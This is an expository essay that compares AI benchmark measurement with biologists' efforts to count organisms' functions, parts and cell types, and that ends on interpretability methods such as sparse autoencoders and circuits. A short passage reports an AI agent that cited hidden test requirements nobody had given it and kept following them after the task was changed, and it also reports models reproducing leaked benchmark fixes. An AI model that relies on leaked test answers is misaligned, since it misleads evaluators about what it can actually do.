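# Measuring the growth of general capability in AI systems: what biology's attempts to measure complexity offer

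## What a capability is, and why a task score does not measure it

Evaluators test artificial intelligence (AI) models by setting them tasks and recording how often the models succeed. These tests, known as benchmarks, cover subjects such as programming, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, and developers usually publish the results when they release a model. Companies, governments and forecasters also want to know how much a model can do in general, and how fast that is growing from one generation of models to the next. There is no agreed way to work out either from benchmark results.

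Biologists have had similar trouble with animals. McShea (2000), in *Functional Complexity in Organisms*, begins with a cat and a clam. The cat seems more capable because it seems able to do more different things, but nobody has compiled a list of functions for any organism or has a reliable method for compiling one. A function, in McShea's sense, is a task that natural selection shaped the organism to perform. To count functions directly, a biologist would need to know the selective forces that acted on the species over its whole history, and biologists know very little about those for any given species. Reasoning from what an animal must need to do is no better, because clams may have vast numbers of functions that people, used to their own bodies and surroundings, would find hard to imagine.

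AI evaluators seem to be in much the same position, though McShea does not discuss AI. They have no list of what a large language model (a system trained on text to predict what comes next) can do. Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that most capabilities of interest have no benchmark, and that some, such as writing beautiful poetry or organising a particular person's calendar, may never have a good one.

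### How scores and capabilities come apart

A task score records how well a system did on a given test under given conditions. A capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone has tested for it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes the relation between them as an equation, which in simplified form is

*Y* = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*

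Here *Y* is the score and *θ* is the underlying ability, which may have several dimensions. The function *h* is a particular version of a particular benchmark, *p* is the way the evaluator prompts the model, *r* is the computing budget, *j* is the marking procedure and *ε* is noise. Costa uses the equation to show how many things other than *θ* can change *Y*, and does not fit it to data.

One problem with task scores is saturation, which Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define as the best models' scores being statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. To compute their saturation index, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error to get *R*, then take exp(−*R*²). A value near 1 means the gap is much smaller than its standard error. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored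 0.7 or more.

That count depends heavily on the team's decision to replace the number of questions in each test with its square root, so that very large benchmarks would not dominate. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. Using the square root, the saturation index is about 0.78, which is high. Using all 10,000 questions, it is practically zero, and the two models are easy to tell apart. When the team redid the calculation with full test sizes, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band. The ranking therefore looks fairly solid, but the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated looks much less so.

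When scores on a valid test saturate, the models at the ceiling may have mastered the task. But as Akhtar and colleagues note, scores also bunch together when a test lacks the depth or precision to separate better models from worse, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which has happened. In either case, a model can keep improving while its score stays the same. Developers then tend to drop the test, which breaks the historical record. Several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score.

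Low scores are ambiguous too, because a test can fail to draw out an ability the model has. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of tokens (word fragments) that models could read and write while working on a problem. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with token limits well above the usual ones and repeated attempts allowed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million also added about 12 points, though this result came from only a dozen problems and varied widely. Scores on two other benchmarks, one in software engineering and one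 in medicine, rose by about 0.3 points each.

Some of the larger gains come from generous marking. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, and in half the runs the experimenters told the model after each attempt whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it, which is still substantial. On FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. An evaluator who fixes the budget at a low level will therefore tend to underestimate the newer models more, making progress look slower than it is.

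The marking can also hide an ability. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from open-source software projects, and a model passes a problem if its fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. Of these, 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. In one case the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. These flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500, so a model working only from the descriptions would have struggled to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

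Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, probably because its training data included the problems or material about them. In its written reasoning on one problem, it mentioned a parameter that it connected with a later release of the software. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the problem description did not. Every model OpenAI probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks.

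OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then audited that test too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the flaws cause correct solutions to fail and others let incomplete ones pass, so it is hard to know how much of the 57-point rise came from better programming.

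Training can inflate a benchmark score even when the training data doesn't contain the test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on items that matched benchmark questions in content but not in wording. Accuracy on *other* questions from the same benchmark rose by up to 22 percentage points, and by 10 or 11 when such items made up a realistic share of the training data. Most of the gain did not carry over to similar benchmarks. This experiment separates score from capability more cleanly than any other evidence on training towards a test, because the models improved on the benchmark without improving much at the ability it was meant to measure. Such contamination is probably common. In the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose data is public, the team found equivalents of 76% of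 the questions in one programming benchmark and all of those in another.

More direct leaks also seem to be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits of an AI agent that, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements nobody had given it. Its predecessor had never done so. The newer agent kept following those requirements after the auditors changed the task to contradict them.

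### What it is for a model to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin's definition makes sense of most of these cases. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks to avoid assuming that models have intentions. In the fuller version, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions (a prompt, sampling settings, tools) under which, across a range of questions, its output reliably succeeds at X whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of that output.

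They propose testing for "trying" by changing the input and seeing how the model responds. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked to add 23 and 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the evaluator rewords the question. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything will also get the original sum right, but its answer will not change with the numbers, so its success is no evidence that it can add.

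Their running example is a man called Kevin who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin has seen every vase before and memorised the labels, a perfect score shows that he has a good memory, not that he can detect forgeries. If he is an expert working in a badly lit room, a poor score does not show that he lacks the skill. Similarly, a model may score well because it trained on leaked questions, or badly because it ran out of tokens.

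The definition has limits as a measurement tool. An evaluator can establish that a model has an ability by finding conditions in which it succeeds, but nobody can try every set of conditions, so a finding that a model cannot do something is always provisional. The check for whether a model is trying also does not work for some abilities. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that in translation, any change to the input may change the task, which leaves the evaluator nothing to hold constant. The definition also covers only one capability at a time, so it does not determine how many capabilities a model has or how to add them up.

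### Measuring the whole stock

Companies, governments and forecasters want to measure what could be called *accumulated functional capability*, meaning all the distinct things a system can do and how well it does each. A measure of it would have to cover untested abilities, since the tested ones are a small, non-random sample. It would also have to allow comparisons between different kinds of systems, such as a language model working alone and one with a web browser and a team of copies. That requires deciding where the system ends. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model and treat everything around it as conditions, which they admit is largely a convention.

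A measure of capability would also have to show growth over time, even though the tests keep changing. Costa compared six systems that had scores on both MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, a one-point difference on MMLU corresponded to about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), the relation was close to one for one. So whether MMLU-Pro widens the differences between models depends on the scale, and six systems are far too few to settle which scale is right.

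Measurement scales differ in what their numbers mean. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a marathon show who was faster, but the runner in second place may have finished one second or ten minutes behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Calendar years form an interval scale. The time from 1990 to 2000 is as long as the time from 2010 to 2020, but the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000 in any useful sense, because the starting point is a convention. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so a four-kilogram bag of flour is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram one.

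The percentage of questions a model answers correctly is a ratio scale for correct answers, but at best an ordinal scale for the ability behind them. Going from 40% to 50% may take far more improvement in ability than going from 80% to 90%, or far less. Determining whether AI progress is speeding up requires an interval scale, and calling one model twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale.

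Counting functions is appealing partly because a count has a natural zero and an apparently natural unit, but functions are not always equal or clearly separate. McShea notes that black bears and grey squirrels can both climb trees, but squirrels do it better, so a proper measure would weight each function by how well the animal performs it. Baleen whales feed by swimming forward, so feeding and propulsion together should perhaps count as more than one function but less than two. Chewing could count as one function, or be split into chewing plants and chewing insects. The same questions arise for AI models, where it is not obvious whether writing Python and writing JavaScript are one ability, two, or something in between.

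Biologists cannot count an organism's functions, so they have mostly measured other things. They use "complexity" in two main senses. The first is the number of different kinds of parts at a given level of organisation, such as the number of cell types in an animal, which McShea argues can stand in for the number of functions. The second is the number of levels of parts within wholes, so an animal built of cells sits one level above a free-living single cell. Biologists also identify major transitions, the points in the history of life at which the way information was stored or passed on changed, or at which something new came to count as an individual. They also measure function as information, based on how rare the configurations that perform a function are among all possible ones. AI evaluators have mostly used statistical measures instead, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and the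 time horizon. The index is a single scale fitted to scores on many benchmarks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

### Where the analogy with organisms is weakest

Organisms get their functions from natural selection, whereas models get their abilities from training and design. Selection gives McShea's counts a definite answer, at least in principle. For example, chewing plants and chewing insects are two functions if ancestral animals varied independently and heritably in how well they did each, and if selection acted on both. Biologists can seldom find out whether these conditions held.

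Design can play the same role. McShea compares a Swiss Army knife with a screwdriver and is fairly confident of the list of functions for each, because engineers designed every tool for a purpose. Language models seem to fall between design and selection. Their developers choose the training data and the objective but do not design most of the resulting abilities one by one, so there is no designer's list of functions. Training resembles selection in that it keeps changes that improve performance, but it typically optimizes a broad objective, such as predicting text, and leaves no record of separate pressures for separate abilities.

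A capability is also a broader notion than a function in McShea's sense. A circus bear that has learned to ride a bicycle has a capability, but McShea would not count it as a function because no bear was ever selected for it. Evaluators would want to count the equivalent in a model, and might care about it most if it were dangerous. In another sense that biologists use, a structure's function is whatever it currently contributes to some capacity of the organism, regardless of history. That sense fits models better, and McShea thinks the argument linking parts to functions could be adapted to it. But the argument as it stands depends on selection keeping functions from interfering with one another, so applying it to a neural network would require separate evidence that training does the same.

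## Counting the kinds of parts in an organism

Because biologists cannot list an animal's functions, many have counted its organs, cell types or behaviours and used the total as a stand-in for the number of functions. They usually did not explain why the two numbers should rise together, but McShea tried to.

### From functions to parts

A part, in McShea's sense, is a set of components that interact strongly with each other and much less with their surroundings. A cell is a part, and so is each mitochondrion (a structure that supplies energy) inside it. Marbles scattered on a floor are not a part, because nothing connects them. Four people on a conference call form a part, even if they are in different countries, but any three of them do not, because they interact just as much with the fourth. Behaviours can also be parts, because the components of a coordinated pattern of nerve and muscle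 activity interact strongly. Parts of the same kind are counted once, so a cell with 100 mitochondria has no more kinds of parts than one with 10.

This definition does not depend on function, so a rock is a part whether or not anyone grinds corn with it. McShea keeps parts and function separate so that the link between them is a factual claim that could turn out to be false.

The argument for the link is that natural selection tends to place functions in parts, so an animal with more functions should have more kinds of parts. Chewing, for example, needs jaws, muscles and nerves to act in the right order, so they must be well connected. It also needs protection from whatever else the animal is doing. A mammal can eat while walking only if the two systems don't interfere with each other, and a bird could hardly catch insects in flight if every snap of its beak made a wing jerk. A part meets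 both needs because it has strong connections within it and weak connections to the outside.

McShea's comparison of a Swiss Army knife with a screwdriver shows how this could work. The knife has a separate fold-out blade, saw, can opener and screwdriver. Someone who didn't know what the can opener was for could still count the tools and conclude that the knife does more than the screwdriver. McShea expects the number of parts to correlate with the number of functions, but not to equal it. An ordinary screwdriver, for example, has a handle and a shaft but only one function.

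Counting parts avoids only some of the five difficulties McShea lists with counting functions. A part count doesn't measure how well an animal performs a function. Bears and squirrels both have claws, and the count is no higher for the better climber. It also doesn't settle how much to count when functions overlap, as feeding and swimming do in baleen whales. McShea thinks a formal treatment would measure a continuous "quantity of function" instead of a whole number.

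Functions are also nested within other functions. Moving about is a function of the whole animal, contracting is a function of a muscle within a limb, and the fibres in the muscle have smaller functions. McShea counts only functions that directly affect how the whole animal performs. He does not separately count the function of one small blood vessel, for example, because if it becomes blocked, the body can partly restore the supply and the circulation keeps working. Parts are nested in a similar way, so a biologist following this rule counts only those one level below the whole animal.

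Part counts do more to reduce observer bias. People know their own bodies best and are used to machines, whose functions engineers have arranged in ways that are easy to understand, but organisms may work quite differently. McShea suspects that counting functions indirectly, by counting parts, is more reliable than counting them directly, because parts can at least be inspected. Counting parts also makes the divisions less arbitrary. Whether chewing is one function or two depends on a history of selection that biologists can rarely recover, but they can often see where one structure ends and another begins.

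### How many functions can share a part

The number of parts would be a poor guide to the number of functions if one part could serve any number of them. Some parts do serve more than one. A backbone supports an animal and helps it move, and a freshwater mollusc's shell may provide defence, ballast and a store of calcium.

To work out when functions can share a component, McShea treats each function as a repeating sequence of states. In chewing, for example, the lower jaw moves through positions that pierce, shear and grind. Two functions can share a component only if they need it in compatible states at the same moment. The shell can do three jobs because none of them requires it to change. Conflicts become more likely as functions share more components, or as the sequences become longer and more complicated. McShea expects the chance of successful sharing to fall exponentially as the number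 of functions rises, so most parts should have one or a few functions and hardly any should have many.

The argument needs this low variation because it limits the error in the proxy. Suppose the number of functions per part averages *m*, with standard deviation *s*, and varies independently from part to part. An organism with *N* kinds of parts then has about *Nm* functions, and the typical error, as a fraction of that total, is

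*s* / (*m*√*N*)

The error shrinks as *N* grows, so the proxy can work for an organism with many parts even if *s* is fairly large. McShea credits this point to the palaeontologist David Raup.

The formula also shows that the spread in functions per part matters only relative to the average. Suppose 70% of parts have one function, 20% have two and 10% have three. With ten kinds of parts, the typical error is about 15%. If every number of functions from 0 to 100 were equally common, it would rise only to about 18%. The error would be much larger if a few parts had enormous numbers of functions. If one part in 100 had 1,000 functions and the rest had one each, an organism with 100 kinds of parts would be about as likely to have 100 functions as 1,099. The limit on sharing is useful mainly because it rules out such cases, and anyone counting features or circuits inside an AI model would need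 a similar reason to rule them out.

The comparison also assumes that different species have roughly the same average number of functions per part. If each of a cat's parts performed twice as many functions as a clam's, part counts would understate the difference between the animals. McShea considers the assumption safest for closely related species.

Parts that do different jobs at different times are a harder problem. People use the windpipe for both breathing and speech, but usually not at the same moment, so McShea does not treat this as true overlap. In George Oster and Edward O. Wilson's model of social insects, the maximum number of castes in a colony rises only with the logarithm of the number of tasks. If organisms followed the same rule, those with many functions would have huge numbers of functions per part. McShea replies that workers do most tasks one at a time, so a caste is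 really many kinds of parts. This reply preserves the theory, but it means that the theory's parts are not always the ones a biologist can see, as with a human hand, which looks like one part but does many jobs in turn.

McShea and E. P. Venit counted the visible, bounded structures in bryozoans, small colonial animals that mostly stay in one place. They looked for structures one level below the individual animal, using dissections, photographs and drawings at low magnification. This method misses very small parts and physiological systems spread through the body. It assumes that the visible parts are a representative sample of all the parts, which is more plausible for bryozoans than for animals with rich behaviour.

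### What biologists have counted

In 1975 Thomas Schopf and colleagues made a rough comparison of various groups of organisms by counting the anatomical terms that biologists use for each. They found about 1,000 terms for mammals and 300 for clams. Mammals still had the higher count after an adjustment for the number of genera or families in each group. But this may be because anatomists have studied mammals more closely, and a count of terms cannot distinguish that from a real difference in anatomy.

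Biologists more often count cell types. In 1988 John Tyler Bonner argued that selection for efficiency favours division of labour among cells, and that the maximum number of cell types in animals has tended to rise over the history of life. In *Morphological complexity increase in metazoans* (1994), Valentine, Collins and Meyer plotted the number of cell types in animals against the dates at which their body plans appeared, and found that the maximum rose by about one cell type every 3 million years. Living animals range from four cell types in placozoans, which are tiny and very simple, to over 200 in humans and their close relatives. The data also fitted computer models in which the number of cell types went up or down at random, so a rising maximum does not by itself show that evolution favours more cell types.

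Larger organisms tend to have more cell types, as the division-of-labour argument predicts, but the increase is slow. Across species from 14 independent origins of multicellular life, the scaling reported in *The evolution of multicellular complexity* implies that an organism with ten times as many cells has about 29% more cell types.

These counts depend on what qualifies as a type. Valentine, in *Early metazoan evolution and the concept of progress*, says that such ranges use "a lumper's definition", and the estimate of one type per 3 million years groups different nerve cells together. Bueckle, Herr and colleagues (2026), in *Cell Type Populations for 3D Anatomical Structures of the Human Reference Atlas*, find no consensus on the number even for humans. Published estimates run from 400 major types to 3,358, and Bueckle and colleagues suggest that adult mammals might have close to 10,000.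 They give the example of the amacrine cell, a kind of nerve cell in the retina, which can count as one type, two by the chemical signals it uses, 25 by shape or 73 by gene activity.

If biologists applied each definition of a cell type consistently, switching definitions might not change the ranking of animals, but it would change the estimated rate of growth. A rise to 10,000 cell types over about 600 million years is roughly 50 times as fast as a rise to 200 over the same period. Because biologists have examined human and mouse brains far more closely than most invertebrates, finer categories would probably also widen the apparent gap between mammals and other animals.

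Counting genes seems more objective, but it gives a very different answer. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has 959 cells (*WormBase in 2022*). It has 19,981 annotated genes, according to *Advancing Strongyloides omics data*. The three main lists of human protein-coding genes have 19,268 genes in common, and another 2,603 appear in only one or two of the lists (Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress, 2025, *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*). So humans and worms have about the same number of genes. Yet *Protein Family Expansions and Biological Complexity* gives estimates of about 170 cell types for vertebrates and 30 or fewer for nematodes, the group that includes *C. elegans*.

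Valentine (2000), in *Two genomic paths to the evolution of complexity in bodyplans*, found a similar mismatch among invertebrates, whose gene number correlates little with their anatomical complexity. One likely reason is that a single gene can produce several proteins and take part in many processes, depending on how the cell regulates it. Genes are also several levels below the whole animal, and Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, note that complexity at one level is often a poor guide to complexity at another. McShea's argument concerns parts just below the level of the whole organism, so the worm's gene count does not refute it.

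The case against gene number rests on the belief that humans have more functions than worms. They very probably do, but nobody has counted the functions of either. *A survey of putative secreted and transmembrane proteins* reports that more than 1,300 of the worm's genes appear to encode chemical sensors. Some of these may give the worm abilities that a count of cell types would miss. Biologists trust cell types over genes partly because cell types give the ranking they already expected.

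### Counting traits by their effect on fitness

Tenaillon, Silander and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach*, estimate the number of genetically independent traits that affect an organism's fitness, which avoids having to choose a kind of part to count. Two traits count as one if no mutation can change one without changing the other. This is close to McShea's test for separate functions, which also requires independent variation and selection. The number also depends on the environment. An organism that can digest both lactose and glucose counts as more complex than one that can digest only glucose, but only where it may encounter lactose.

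The method uses a geometric model that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1930. Each trait is an axis in a space with *n* dimensions, and fitness is highest at one point and falls with distance from it. Harmful mutations push a population away from that point. Selection keeps large populations close to it, but in small populations chance can overwhelm selection. A small population loses more fitness the more traits it has to maintain.

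For organisms with one copy of each gene, the average fitness at which a population settles, as a fraction of the maximum, is

*F* = (1 − 1/(2*N* − 1))^(*n*/*Q*)

Here *N* is the effective population size and *Q* describes how the decline in fitness curves with distance. If *Q* = 1, a population of 15 should settle at about 70% of maximum fitness when the organism has 10 traits, and at about 21% when it has 45. For a population of 1,250, the figures are over 99% and about 98%. By measuring fitness at several population sizes, a biologist can infer *n*, the number of traits, without identifying any of them.

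Tenaillon and colleagues did this for two viruses. They evolved ΦX174, which infects bacteria, for 450 generations at five population sizes, using a chemical to speed up mutation. They used another team's published experiments on vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects animals.

| Virus | Genome length (bases) | Genes | Estimated traits (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΦX174 | 5,386 | 11 | 45 (42–49) |
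| Vesicular stomatitis virus | 11,161 | 5 | 10 (8–12) |

ΦX174 has the shorter genome but comes out more than four times as complex as the other virus. That is plausible, because ΦX174 has more genes and depends on at least 13 components of its host just to copy itself, while the other virus needs little from its host. Of all the counts here, this one comes closest to measuring function, because useless parts don't add to it.

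It is much less reliable as a number. The narrow intervals hold only if the model is right. The data determine only the ratio *n*/*Q*, so if *Q* were 2 instead of 1, ΦX174 would have about 90 traits. The experiments on vesicular stomatitis virus lasted only about 40 generations, and not every population had clearly settled. Another team, working from the sizes of mutational effects, had estimated about one trait for the same virus and two or three for fruit flies and *C. elegans*. Tenaillon and colleagues give good reasons to distrust those figures, including noisy fitness measurements, but the two methods still differ tenfold on one of the simplest organisms. The approach also can't be used on animals such as cats, because it needs populations that biologists can breed until their fitness settles.

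### Parts that add no function

Another weakness of part counts is that they can rise without the organism doing anything new. McShea himself later helped develop one version of this objection in *The Zero-Force Evolutionary Law* (McShea and Brandon 2010), which uses the example of a new picket fence. The pickets are identical at first, but then pollen stains one, an animal chips the paint on another, and a third starts to rot. The fence now has more kinds of parts, though nobody has improved it. McShea and Brandon argue that differences between parts also tend to accumulate in any evolving system with variation and heredity, unless selection or some other constraint prevents it. Their measure of complexity includes useless and even harmful kinds of parts, because biologists cannot test whether selection favours complexity if the definition already includes function.

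Fleming and McShea (2013), in *Drosophila mutants suggest a strong drive toward complexity in evolution*, looked for this tendency in laboratory fruit flies, which escape most of the pressures of life in the wild. They reviewed descriptions of 1,955 mutants and could use 916. A normal fly's two matching wings count as one kind of part, but if only one wing changes, the fly has two kinds. By this measure, the mutants were significantly more complex than normal flies. The mutations counted as increasing complexity included one that gave flies notched wings with irregular veins and another that shortened some of the legs, though neither seems likely to have added a new function.

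The flies show that mutation can raise a part count, but they provide little evidence of how many such changes survive in nature. The law is also in dispute. *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law* (Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues, 2012) proposes a rival law under which complexity stays the same unless something causes it to change.

A second theory, constructive neutral evolution, describes how useless additions can become permanent. Suppose protein A does a job on its own, and protein B happens to bind to it. A mutation then damages A so that it works only with B attached. Because B is already there, the mutation does no harm and can spread by chance. The cell now needs two proteins for a job that one used to do, and further mutations make it less and less likely that A will work alone again. *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems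 in multivariate 'complexity space'* explains that the zero-force law predicts that existing parts will become more different from one another, while constructive neutral evolution predicts that there will be more parts.

RNA editing may be an example. Some single-celled parasites use more than 70 proteins to make thousands of corrections to the RNA copies of certain genes. Most organisms don't need this machinery because their genes don't contain the errors. On the neutral account, the editing system came first, and the errors built up because it made them harmless. Experiments that remove one part at a time would not reveal this, because losing protein B or the editing machinery would now harm the cell. The part would look functional even though it has added nothing to what the organism can do.

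The simplest defense of part-counting is that useless parts take resources to build and maintain, so selection will tend to remove them. McShea made this argument in 2000, but conceded that the way organisms develop might preserve "a great number" of parts with no function. Part counts can also still work as a proxy if useless parts make up a similar share of the total in every species being compared. That assumption is reasonable for close relatives but much less safe for a trend over hundreds of millions of years, because the share could have grown along with the total.

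Another option is to subtract the background increase. *A Quantitative Formulation Of Biology's First Law* (McShea, Wang and Brandon, 2019) gives equations that divide a rise in complexity into the amount the zero-force law predicts and a remainder due to selection and constraint. This would help to show whether selection had increased complexity or limited it. The remainder would still not be a count of functions, since parts can also diverge at random and acquire uses later.

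The defenders' best evidence comes from cells. A cell living alone has to feed, move and protect itself, while a cell inside an animal can leave much of that to the rest of the body. If cells that do more have more kinds of parts, free-living cells should have more kinds than cells inside animals. In a small sample, McShea found that they did, and the difference was statistically significant. This suggests that cells lose parts they no longer need, which people who count parts have to assume. But the test relies on a judgement about which cells have more to do, and McShea thought "considerable skepticism" was appropriate until stronger tests were available.

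## Counting features, circuits and skills inside an AI model

Biologists can count parts such as cells and bones because they can see the boundaries around them. Researchers can inspect every number in a neural network, since a computer stores them all, but no visible boundaries divide those numbers into parts. A language model consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers and joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, and the weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When the model processes text, its neurons take on values called activations, which it uses to compute the next word.

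To apply McShea's argument to such a network, an evaluator needs to find units that are strongly connected internally and partly isolated from everything around them. AI researchers have proposed several units for analysing networks, but not with McShea's definition in mind, so testing these units against it extends his argument beyond what he or they have shown.

### Parameters

The number of parameters is the easiest thing to count, and developers of open models usually publish it. It seems to resemble genome size, which is also easy to measure and only loosely tied to function, as Tenaillon and colleagues' two viruses suggest.

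Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, ran 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Their results include these:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 21.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 90 | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 1.5 | 35.3% |
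| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 14 | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 32 | 74.8% |
| Davinci-002 | 175 | 15.7% |

Larger models score higher within each family, but a larger model from one family does not always outscore a smaller one from another. The DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters slightly outscores a Llama model nearly 29 times its size, probably because DeepSeek trained its model to write out its reasoning before answering. Davinci-002 does even worse for its size, but its score may understate what it can do because it had no training in following instructions. Zhou and colleagues note that such models often repeat a question instead of answering it.

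A single parameter also doesn't meet McShea's definition of a part. It has no components to hold together, and it isn't isolated. As *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out, the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

### Neurons and superposition

Researchers once hoped that individual neurons would be the basic units, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One proposed cause is superposition. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger and less tangled one. The ordinary network can represent more features than it has neurons because each feature is a direction spread across many neurons.

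For example, a network with two neurons can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart, even though only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5. The network can discard the false readings by setting negative values to zero. If two features are both active at strength 1, they interfere, and each reads only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well as long as the features seldom occur together.

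Superposition breaks the isolation condition, because changing a neuron to alter one feature also disturbs the others that share it. It also weakens McShea's argument that conflicts between functions limit most parts to one or a few functions. Features in superposition avoid most conflicts by being active at different times, like breathing and speech in the windpipe. A neuron might therefore serve a great many features, and the number of neurons would then be a poor guide to the number of functions.

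### Features

Researchers try to undo superposition with a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations at one point in the model, a list *x* of *n* numbers, and converts them into a longer list *f* of *m* numbers, most of which are zero. It then tries to reconstruct the original list:

*f* = *σ*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Here *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and *σ* is a function that removes negative values and keeps most entries at zero. Training minimises

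‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λS*(*f*)

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries of *f* at once. The researcher sets the balance with *λ*. Each column of *W*₂ is a candidate feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. One might respond to base64, for example, which is a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters.

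The researcher also chooses *m*, the size of this "dictionary" of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of a small language model, GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. If the model had a definite set of features, the dictionaries should converge on it as they get larger.

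Leask and colleagues found that autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes produced different features. When they copied features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others made it worse because they repeated information it already had. When the team trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, many of them split into smaller features. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

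The penalty on active entries helps to explain this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe a blue square with two of them, while a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one. The penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though it contains no extra information. With ten colours and ten shapes, the count could be 20 or 100.

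A larger dictionary also tends to split broad features into narrower ones. A single base64 feature can become three, for letters, digits and encoded text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that the method "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so a split is weak evidence of how the model itself organises the information.

Counts of cell types also depend on how finely biologists divide them, but biologists can state their criterion and apply it to another animal. Dictionary size is not such a criterion. An evaluator could instead set a required reconstruction accuracy and compare how large a dictionary each model needs to reach it. The result would differ between models, but it would still depend on *λ* and on which layer the evaluator examined.

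Even autoencoders trained on the same data can "learn different features", according to the title of a 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), likewise warns against treating any one dictionary as the unique set of features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique set exists, and suggest choosing whatever dictionary size suits the task. That is sensible for studying a particular behaviour, but it doesn't give evaluators a number they can compare across models.

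### Circuits

A sparse autoencoder does not measure how strongly a model's components interact, so it doesn't test either of McShea's conditions. Research on circuits, groups of connected units that carry out a computation together, comes closer to testing them.

Gao and colleagues trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance.

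In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects the opening mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. A component called an attention head then carries that information to the end of the text. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. McShea's definition allows for partial isolation, so the circuit seems a reasonable candidate for a part. But the other 32 connections suggest that some of its components also have other functions.

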